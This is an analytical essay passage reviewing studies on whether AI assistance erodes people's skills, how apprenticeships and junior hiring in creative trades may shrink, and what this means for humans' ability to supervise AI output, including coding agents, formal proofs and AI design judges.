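*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports how people performed minutes after losing access to AI. In the first experiment, 354 adults worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that was already loaded with each problem and its answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

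Some of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The team excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. The second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone on easy problems before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. A third experiment found similar harm in reading comprehension.

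The AI group had just had less practice than the control group, which is a small case of missed learning. It isn't skill decay, because adults can't have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group may also have stopped trying when the AI was removed, especially since nobody's pay depended on correct answers. A test the next day would help to separate these two explanations.

A larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, is a clearer case of missed learning, because the exam tested what the practice was supposed to teach. Bastani and colleagues published the results in 2025, and *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, summarises them. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but their grades were 17% lower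 than those students' in a later exam taken without it. For another group, a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld solutions removed most of the harm.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write a 500-word essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Everyone took a five-question test immediately afterwards, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, all without help.

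| | AI allowed | AI forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Test a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The first gain is modest, about a third of a question per student. Separately from the tests, graders rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

According to the students' chat logs, 61% of those who used the AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who worked with it and those who did both still scored above the control group a week later. Those who only had it do the work submitted better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. The evidence on this last group is thin, because 9% is about seven people if half the students were allowed AI and 70% of those used it, as Contractor and Reyes report.

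Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. A plausible reason is that the AI showed each writer a good version of the letter they were struggling with. An example can teach a lot about writing cover letters, which have well-known conventions, but perhaps less about writing short stories.

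Some workers also seem to learn from AI on the job. Riva and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant drew on the messages of the best performers. When the assistant was down, the agents kept part of their productivity gains.

These results conflict less than they appear to. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI could do what the quiz tested. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, it mostly explained the topic, and students still had to understand the explanation. Those students also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. An illustrator who asks an AI why shadows on snow look blue still has to paint the snow, while one who asks for a snowy street gets a finished picture.

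The fixed 35 minutes may also have helped. Students who used AI to save effort could not leave early, so they could spend the spare time learning. At home, they might have finished early instead.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
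|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to check code and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored nearly as well as those without AI and took slightly less time. The people who used AI for checking and repair scored lowest, which should worry anyone who expects a second AI tool to find the faults in pictures made by the first.

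But people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have chosen the better approaches. In Liu's second experiment, 37 people who had access to AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. An unused tool can hardly have taught them anything, so most of that gap probably reflects differences that already existed between the two groups. People who asked for hints solved 76% and people who asked for answers solved 65%, and some of that gap may also reflect existing differences.

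Bastani's experiment is better evidence for hints because the researchers assigned students to the different versions. It suggests that a tool should leave learners to do whatever they will later have to do or judge alone. For example, a program might point out to a beginning illustrator that a tower and the street below it don't share a vanishing point, but leave her to work out which is wrong and fix it. P14, the hobbyist who lets AI add the base colours, keeps practising drawing but gets less practice with colour.

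Riva and colleagues suggest, as proposals to test, that learners should attempt a task before seeing the AI's answer and that employers should measure what people can do unaided as well as what they produce. They also describe an experiment in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice than from a well-taught class, so a tool can protect learning without being slow.

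Software that makes people stop and think first may still be unpopular. In another experiment that Riva and colleagues cite, people relied less on bad AI advice when the program did this, but they liked it less. An illustrator who is paid by the picture has a reason to switch such a feature off, because it slows the work.

It is less clear how to protect people who already have a skill. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators work by hand for part of each shift. The Polish doctors got similar practice, doing 47% of their examinations without AI after the software arrived. If the software did cause the fall in detection, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

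### Patent lawyers who corrected drafts without AI

A trial with patent lawyers is the closest anyone has come to testing supervision after months of AI use. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, with and without an AI drafting assistant. Under the plan described in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lawyers would draft part of a patent from an inventor's notes, then criticise and correct two sample drafts. Experts who didn't know which lawyers had AI would score the results. Correcting someone else's draft means finding and fixing faults, so it is much closer to supervision than a quiz is.

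*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that lawyers with AI wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. At the end of the trial, everyone corrected drafts without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used AI showed stronger judgement than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them had high scores and more had low scores.

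The senior lawyers' skills improved rather than decayed. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports their advantage as 0.45 standard deviations. They may have learned from the AI's drafts, or from correcting many of them. The trial plan also included training in how to use the tool well, so lawyers who start using a chatbot without it might not do as well.

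The result for juniors is easy to misread. "No average gain" means that they did about as well as juniors who had worked without AI, which isn't evidence that they missed any learning. But the trial could hardly have detected it if they had. According to the Korean summary, only 24 juniors took the final test, 7 of whom had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and 7, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

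2.8 × √(1/17 + 1/7) = 1.26 standard deviations,

or nearly three times the seniors' advantage. AI could have helped or harmed the juniors a good deal without anyone noticing.

Autor nonetheless warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence" in an interview for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The warning is reasonable even without evidence of harm, because AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors', and a partner who saw only the drafts would think the juniors were catching up.

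The trial has other weaknesses. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed it, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. Google funded the trial and supplied the tool. The main results compare drafts written with AI and corrections made without it, so they don't show whether anyone had become worse at drafting alone.

### What writers say about their own skills

No one appears to have run a comparable trial with illustrators, designers or novelists. The largest study of creative workers' skills, *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026), surveyed 403 people who write for a living about how far they saw generative AI as a rival and how far as a collaborator. Those who saw it as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported being more productive and satisfied.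 People who felt strongly both ways reported high productivity and a lot of skill maintenance, but less satisfaction than those who saw it only as a collaborator.

Varanasi and colleagues conclude that collaborating with AI erodes writers' skills over the long term, but they did not test anyone's writing. They measured how much writers did to maintain their skills, partly because writers may not notice their own decline. This is a poor substitute for testing, since a writer who practises a lot could still be getting worse, and one who rarely practises might have a skill that needs little upkeep. It is also unclear whether seeing AI as a rival drives writers to practise, or whether writers who love working by hand are more likely to resent AI.

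Interviews can show the range of people's experiences, but not how common those experiences are or whether people describe them accurately. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* reports that, among 38 Dutch professionals, some thought generative AI had improved their skills, some noticed little change and some felt less able to work without it. Anthropic's staff gave similarly mixed accounts in a company survey. Even in the simple setting of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students without AI overestimated how much it would have raised their scores.

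The results from programming and mathematics may not carry over to art. Code and fractions have right answers, so learners soon find out when they are wrong, but an illustrator has to notice for herself that a pose looks stiff. Practice by hand might therefore be more important to her. Good examples might also be more useful, though, and a generator can supply plenty of them.

### A trial with illustrators

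To find out, researchers would need both working illustrators and beginners, because only the illustrators have a skill to lose. Within each group, the researchers could randomly assign people to work for six months without generative tools, with an ordinary image generator, or with a program that comments on drawings but never draws. Everyone would work to the same briefs and record their drawing hours. If the people with generators drew as much as everyone else, researchers would learn little about what happens when people stop drawing.

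Everyone would take the same tests at the start, at the end, and a month after the researchers withdrew all the AI tools. The last test matters because the Polish and Norwegian results may differ only in timing. A lapse in attention should disappear quickly once people work without AI again, while a lost skill should take longer to return.

In one test, people would draw a scene by hand from a written brief to measure their making skill. The others would measure judgement with the same tasks as the proposed year-long experiment on beginners, including explaining planted faults. Assessors who didn't know which tools anyone had used would score making and judgement separately.

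The study would need about 98 people in each of its six groups at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.4)² = 98). If people dropped out as often as the patent lawyers did, it would have to start with about 143 per group, or roughly 860 in total. Leaving out the program that only comments would cut the total to about 570.

The most informative outcome would be if beginners with generators drew much worse than those who worked by hand but explained the planted faults just as well, because it would show that people can learn to supervise pictures without learning to make them. Shen and Tamkin's debugging scores suggest that the beginners with generators would explain fewer of the faults, but those scores are limited evidence because they come from 52 programmers and one afternoon's quiz.

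## Where the next generation of skilled supervisors would come from

Beginners in a working trade get much of their practice from junior jobs, whereas in an experiment researchers arrange months of it for them. A studio hires a newcomer to draw backgrounds or clean up other people's files, and she learns the craft by working near people who are better at it. If the studio uses a generative tool for the backgrounds instead, she may lose both the job and the practice, and the trade may later run short of people who can supervise the tool.

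### The apprenticeship bargain

Few beginners can afford to pay an expert for years of teaching, and a bank can't repossess a skill if they default on a loan. Employers therefore train apprentices in exchange for cheap labour. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

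The title refers to the economist Gary Becker, who argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because rivals can hire the workers once they are trained. Firms can avoid this problem if juniors' work earns them enough to cover the cost of training before the juniors leave.

Suppose a studio pays a junior illustrator $45,000 a year and spends $15,000 of a senior illustrator's time teaching her. She draws backgrounds worth $50,000 and does $20,000 of other work, so the studio makes $10,000 on her. Then the studio starts using an image generator that produces the backgrounds for almost nothing. The junior now brings in $20,000 and costs $60,000, so the studio loses $40,000 a year on her.

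The studio might still hire her as an investment. Suppose a year of training would make her worth $100,000 more to whoever employs her next, but the studio expects to keep only 30% of that because she may leave or demand higher pay. It would spend $40,000 to gain $30,000, so it doesn't hire her. Training her would have produced a net gain of $60,000, shared between her and her later employers. Every studio faces the same choice, and each would rather hire someone another studio trained.

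### When training still pays

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how good AI can get before this bargain fails. AI reduces what a beginner can offer, but it may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the employer more to teach and more to gain. In the current version of the paper, training is sure to be at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person's output is more than *e* (about 2.72) times that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

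A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. A studio gives its trainee training but no wage, and keeps everything she produces. If it teaches her too much too soon, she will leave and sell her skill elsewhere. If she and the studio both discount future money at 20% a year, her output can grow by about 20% a year without giving her a reason to leave before her training ends.

The studio has to decide how much to teach a trainee at the start. The more it teaches her then, the more she produces each year, but the sooner she finishes training. When a trainee starts at output *x*, an expert produces *X* and the discount rate is *r*, training lasts ln(*X*/*x*)/*r* years and earns the studio *x* ln(*X*/*x*)/*r* in present value. The studio earns the most when *x* = *X*/*e*, or about 37% of an expert's output.

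AI makes no difference to the bargain while it is worse than a trainee at that starting level. Once it is better, the studio has to teach her past AI's level before her work is worth anything, which leaves less training to keep her with. For an expert who produces $100,000 a year:

| Output a trainee needs to beat AI | Her starting output | Length of training | Studio's earnings from her, in today's money |
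|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $36,800 | 5.0 years | $184,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | 0.5 years | $47,000 |

If teaching the trainee costs the studio $60,000 in total, the studio will stop hiring trainees before AI reaches the level in the last row. But if AI also raised the expert's output to $300,000, the ratio in that row would be 3.3, training would again take five years, and the studio would earn about $552,000.

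Nobody seems to have measured this ratio in a creative trade. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company could compare what a highly trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone. The comparison would have to be in money. P2's output has risen far more than her pay, so counting drawings would probably exaggerate what her training is worth.

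### Learning from weaker experts

A trade could lose skill even if every beginner found a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each beginner works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. In the model, when machines take over some of the simple work, the best experts need fewer beginners. The beginners they no longer need go to weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach.

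In Ide's numerical example, the number of juniors per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the simple work better and more experts can afford to produce. Growth then slows from about 30% to 10% a generation, and by the third generation output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

The best experts would keep more juniors if juniors could pay for their places. But juniors can offer only their labour, and generative tools have made that labour less valuable.

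AI could have the opposite effect if it saved experts a lot of supervision time. An art director who used to run one game with four juniors might run three games with two juniors each, training six people instead of four. Technologies that create new tasks for people would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that it doesn't yet show where the displaced juniors went.

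There is some evidence from other fields that a person's first job has lasting effects. Ide cites research finding that economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. His assumption that juniors copy their mentors exactly is probably too strong for illustration, where anyone can study the best artists' published work. But finished pictures don't show the attempts an artist rejected, which a junior in the same room could see.

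### Surgical trainees who mostly watched

A junior can also keep her job but lose the practice that came with it. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, argues in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* that new technology is disrupting apprenticeship in various professions. His best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study of surgery, for which he observed traditional and robotic operations at five sites over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

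In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees help from the start and gradually do more. With a surgical robot, one surgeon could control the instruments from a console, so trainees spent most of the operation watching. Only a minority became competent with the robot. They specialised early, practised on simulators, studied recordings, and took on difficult work with less supervision than the rules required.

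An art director who can generate a background in a minute has a similar reason not to wait a day for a junior to paint one, although the hospitals' robots were not AI. Because the hospitals still employed trainees, statistics on junior jobs would not have shown this loss of practice.

### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed American evidence, based on payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced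 workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as the apprenticeship models would predict. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers was 18 percentage points, but it fell to 9 once they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs. Or the adjustment may have removed part of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

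Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. They then fell 17 points below it, so the end of the boom can't explain the whole decline.

The payroll data may exaggerate the national picture. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap for young workers was 13.2 points in those data but only 2.2 in a large government survey, which could not rule out a gap of zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's own summary, reports that the two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, so the discrepancy may matter less for design.

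Other studies disagree about the cause, or find little effect. Lambert and Schindler attributed much of the apparent link with AI to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. Ide cites Danish research that found widespread use of chatbots but little measurable effect on earnings, and an American study in which younger workers gained jobs and pay. He also cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

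### Junior jobs in creative trades

Evidence specific to creative work is much weaker. On 30 November 2026 D&AD, the awards charity, published a report on early careers. May (2026), writing for Creative Boom, says that it surveyed 3,444 students and recent graduates in 88 countries and territories, along with 45 practitioners and 20 educators. More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* gives the main results:

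- 65% of the students and graduates thought the industry had become harder to enter.
- 43% said the role they had trained for only partly existed in the form they expected.
- 64% of the practitioners said AI had significantly changed junior roles where they worked.

The last figure represents about 29 people, and a role can change without disappearing. Some practitioners did say that routine tasks that had taught beginners to judge work had disappeared. The students' answers show how they see the industry, but few of them would know how hard it was to enter ten years ago. The obstacles they named most often were a lack of contacts (54%) and experience (52%), both of which existed long before generative tools.

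D&AD's foundation director, Paul Drake, went further, saying that "junior roles are collapsing", according to MarComm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors*. He was urging employers to attend the charity's 2026 graduate festival and gave no count of jobs.

Drawing on experience at several companies, Mehta reports in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills* that junior designers risk accepting AI layouts because they never learned to make their own. This is one practitioner's reflection and includes no measurements.

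Animation and games are harder still to assess. The figures on lost film and television jobs don't separate beginners from veterans. Animation also lost some junior work decades before generative tools. Beginners used to draw the frames between a senior animator's main poses, but American studios began sending much of that drawing to Asia. A studio can evidently manage without training juniors itself as long as someone else does.

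Payroll data by age, job title and task would show whether studios have hired fewer junior illustrators, animators and game artists, and whether the juniors they do hire still draw.

### Why a shortage would take so long to appear

Suppose a trade has 1,000 experts, a thirtieth of whom retire each year. Suppose also that training takes ten years and everyone who starts finishes. To stay the same size, the trade has to take on about 33 beginners a year. Now suppose it takes on only half that number.

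For the first ten years nothing happens to the number of experts, because people who started before the cut are still completing their training. After that, about 17 new experts arrive each year. In year *t*, from year 10 onwards, the trade has

500 + 500 × (29/30)^(*t* − 10) experts.

| Year | Experts, if entry stays halved | Experts, if entry recovers in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
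| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 856 | 856 |
| 30 | 754 | 754 |
| 40 | 681 | 825 |

If entry stays halved, the number of experts eventually approaches 500. Even if the trade doubles its intake as soon as it notices the shortage in year 20, the number keeps falling for another ten years.

The decline could be faster than this. If every expert worked for exactly 30 years and their ages were evenly spread, the number would fall to 833 by year 20 and 500 by year 40.

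Checking only the quality of finished work in year 9 would reveal no problem, because as many experts as ever are supervising it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes this argument about the whole economy, attributing today's gains from AI mainly to people who developed their judgement before AI existed and warning that the gains may not outlast them. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants.

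The number of trainees is a much earlier warning sign. In this example, it falls from about 333 to 167 over the first ten years, before the number of experts drops at all.

### Teaching oneself, or paying for school

Beginners might not need employers to train them if AI can teach them. In some experiments, students who asked AI to explain things did better when they later worked without it. A patient tutor that costs almost nothing could help people who would never have got a junior job get into illustration.

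Beginners who learn from a tutor still need an income. A junior job gives a beginner perhaps forty paid hours a week near the work, while someone who earns a living elsewhere may have only evenings to learn. Self-teaching would therefore favour people with family money. People also have to believe that the skill will be worth having. Newcomers largely stopped learning Flash, for example, once it seemed to have no future.

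Learning alone may also be slower. Ide cites a study of a large company where younger engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Beginners can also ask an AI for feedback, but no one appears to have compared AI feedback with feedback from experienced people over several years of learning to draw.

Art schools could do more of the training. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that universities should bring students to the point where they immediately add more than AI can produce alone, mainly by teaching general principles. But the skill this takes rises as AI improves, so students would need longer or better courses, which they or the government would have to pay for. Schools also have trouble imitating a workplace. In D&AD's survey, 73% of the students and graduates felt prepared to enter the industry, but only 14% were very clear about what an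 agency job involves from day to day.

A school would also have to make sure that students did the work themselves. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, proposes compulsory courses with aims that AI cannot fulfil for a student. Mehta suggests design tools that prompt the user for a rough sketch before generating anything. Either would keep some hands-on work in the course, though a student in a hurry could easily switch to another tool.

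### Paying employers to train

D&AD's early-careers report recommends paid placements, mentoring, work on real briefs and time to learn within junior jobs. These would help, but a studio would still lose money on each junior, who might then leave for a rival.

A levy could stop studios from saving money by leaving training to others. Every studio would pay into a fund, and the fund would pay those that trained juniors. In the trade of 1,000 experts, the halved intake eventually leaves about 167 trainee posts empty. If each trainee cost $40,000 a year more than they brought in, as in the earlier example, filling those posts would cost about $6.7 million a year, or $6,700 per expert. It would cost less if trainees began to cover their costs after a few years. The funds that the American musicians' union won from record companies are a partial precedent.

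Trainees could also repay their employers by accepting lower pay for some years after they qualify, or the government could offer them grants or loans. Rayo considers the first option costly for the apprentice and the second costly for society.

What juniors do in a protected job matters as much as whether the job exists. In its August report on AI, D&AD (2026) proposed that agencies redefine junior roles around critique and cultural awareness. This assumes that beginners can learn to criticise work without making much of it. People do learn to notice faults by looking, but there is little evidence that they learn to find the causes that way. It would be safer for juniors to make some of the work by hand and then compare it with the generator's.

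Nuclear power shows that an industry can require practice that daily work no longer provides. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* points out that American regulators require licensed operators to train periodically on simulators for emergencies they rarely meet. Illustrators don't need a license, and bad illustrations don't threaten public safety, so the pressure to keep practicing would have to come from clients, unions or studios.

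### Whether the trade needs as many experts

If a generator lets one person do work that used to take two, a field that needed 1,000 experts may need only 500, and training 1,000 would waste years of the other 500 people's lives. The shortage of hot-metal typesetters does no harm now because printing rarely needs them. The output of better tools may also need less correction, and AI may find more of the faults.

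The number of experts needed also depends on demand. If clients order four times as many pictures because they are cheaper, and each expert can supervise only twice as many as before, a trade that had 1,000 experts will need 2,000. When there are fewer experts, each one's mistakes do more harm, as happened when recorded film music replaced live players.

A trade can't know today whether it will have too many skilled people or too few in twenty years, but it can correct a surplus faster than a shortage. An illustrator whom nobody needs can start looking for other work at once, although retraining may cost her a great deal. Training a new illustrator takes ten years and requires a teacher who can already do the job.

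## What the creative evidence implies for human oversight of AI

Programmers at AI companies are in much the same position as illustrators who correct generated pictures. They direct models that write code, some of which is used to build the next models, and they need enough skill to notice when the code is wrong.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work, so they still had to supervise most of what Claude did. Some feared they were losing the ability to do so. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Bainbridge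 had made the same argument about plant operators.

One engineer explained how expertise might be lost. Debugging by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but it gradually teaches the engineer how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer no longer learns this. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might have, and it took experience to see the danger. Others were less worried. One admitted to getting worse at programming but thought the skills would come back if needed.

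These are people's opinions of their own skills, which nobody tested. Anthropic's usage records do show that its staff stepped in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. That could mean Claude had improved, people had become less careful, or both.

### Directing a coding agent without a background in coding

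A much larger study suggests that people can direct this kind of work without being programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes, runs and repairs code with little step-by-step instruction). On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

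The researchers had Claude read each session and rate the person's expertise in the task, not necessarily in coding. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and catches the case it gets wrong. Claude also judged whether people had achieved their goals. The researchers called a success "verified" if there was also firm evidence for it, such as passed tests, saved code or the person's own confirmation.

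| | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This supports the optimistic view that people can still judge work they lack the skill to make. For example, an accountant who can't write a script can still tell whether its totals are right.

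A biologist who can't draw can check that a generated diagram of a frog's heart has three chambers, because her knowledge of frogs doesn't depend on drawing. Such cases are less common in illustration itself, where knowing why a composition looks unbalanced is much closer to knowing how to draw a balanced one.

Experts reached verified success about twice as often as novices overall, and nearly four times as often in sessions that had run into trouble. Creative work may be similar, since untrained people choose quite well among finished pieces but may struggle to find the cause of a fault.

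Anthropic's measure of success is seriously limited as evidence about supervision because it can't detect errors the user missed. Someone who overlooks a security hole will confirm that the program works, and the session will count as a verified success. People who can't read code are more likely to overlook the hole, so the true gap between software workers and everyone else may be wider than five points. People in other jobs may also know how to code, as many scientists do. Because Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same conversation, someone who merely sounded knowledgeable could have scored higher on both.

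### Why counting missed errors can mislead

Weaker supervision might not matter if the tools improve enough. Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty. A skilled supervisor fixes 80% of the faults, so 2 get through. Years later, the tool is better, but its supervisor fixes only 20% of the faults.

| | Faults per 100 outputs | Share the supervisor fixes | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
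| Early tool, skilled supervisor | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Much better tool, weaker supervisor | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Somewhat better tool, weaker supervisor | 4 | 20% | 3.2 |

The weaker supervisor does at least as well as the skilled one only if the tool makes 2.5 or fewer faults per 100 outputs (2 ÷ 0.8). The tool's fault rate therefore has to fall by three quarters just to make up for the lost skill.

With the much better tool, missed errors would fall from 2 to 1.6, but a skilled supervisor using the same tool would have missed only 0.4. A company that saw only the fall might conclude that the loss of skill did no harm. Total missed errors may also rise if the tool makes work cheaper and the company orders more of it. At 300 outputs instead of 100, the weaker supervisor would miss 4.8.

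The faults that remain may also be harder to see. Suppose 8 of the original 10 faults were obvious, such as a hand with six fingers, and 2 were subtle, such as a shadow that fell the wrong way. The skilled supervisor fixed all the obvious ones and missed both subtle ones. If a new version of the tool makes only the 2 subtle faults, her success rate drops from 80% to zero, though her skill hasn't changed. Yamada's translation students had similar trouble with the errors left in better machine drafts. A falling success rate therefore doesn't prove deskilling. For the same reason, the shrinking gap between expert and lay readers' preferences doesn't show that experts have stopped being useful.

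Some errors also cost more than others. If the 2 faults that got through at first cost $100 each to fix, and the later 1.6 cost $2,000 each, the expected cost rises from $200 to $3,200 even though fewer faults get through. A six-fingered hand is embarrassing, but the cereal copy that would have broken New Zealand's health regulations could have led to legal trouble. Client complaints are an even less reliable guide than the number of faults, because clients miss subtle faults too.

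### When a computer can check the work

People need much less skill to supervise work that a computer can check. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof, which was 17 million lines long, on 20 November 2026. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

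Nobody has to, because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known set of exceptions, lie on a single line. If someone defined the function wrongly, so that it never equalled zero, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. Someone with expertise in the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are far shorter than the proof, and check that the proof doesn't assume anything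 it shouldn't.

Software tests work in a similar way but offer weaker assurance, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody tested. In design, a computer can check even less, since no program can prove that a layout is dull. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that designed mobile apps and other interfaces in Figma, a popular design program. Software checked that each design had the right number of screens and that none was blank. Of the designs that passed, 68% still contained inconsistencies in their data or logic, such as a progress bar that didn't match the number beside it, though a program could probably be written to catch that error.

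### AI models as judges of design

Where proof is impossible, companies can use an automated judge, an AI model that scores or ranks work in place of a person. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared nine such judges with ten professional designers. In two groups of five, the designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators, using criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The judges agreed with the designers' majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%.

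Six of the nine were general-purpose models that compared two pictures and picked the better one. Their choices often seemed to depend more on the order of the pictures than on their content. When the researchers swapped the two pictures, these models chose the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs, which means they picked the other picture the second time.

The designers disagreed a good deal among themselves. All five preferred the same picture in 17.3% of comparisons. They split four to one in 36.1% and three to two in 46.6%. Two designers picked at random from a group would therefore have agreed

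0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 0.576,

or about 58% of the time. They agreed most about whether the text requested in the prompt had appeared correctly, and least about colour harmony.

Zhu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 74.1%, for how often one designer agreed with the majority, but it is inflated because the majority includes the designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on the same measure. Comparing each designer with the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 60%. The automated judges did worse than a typical designer, but by roughly 6 to 10 points rather than 20. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, so it predicted other designers' preferences about as well as a designer did.

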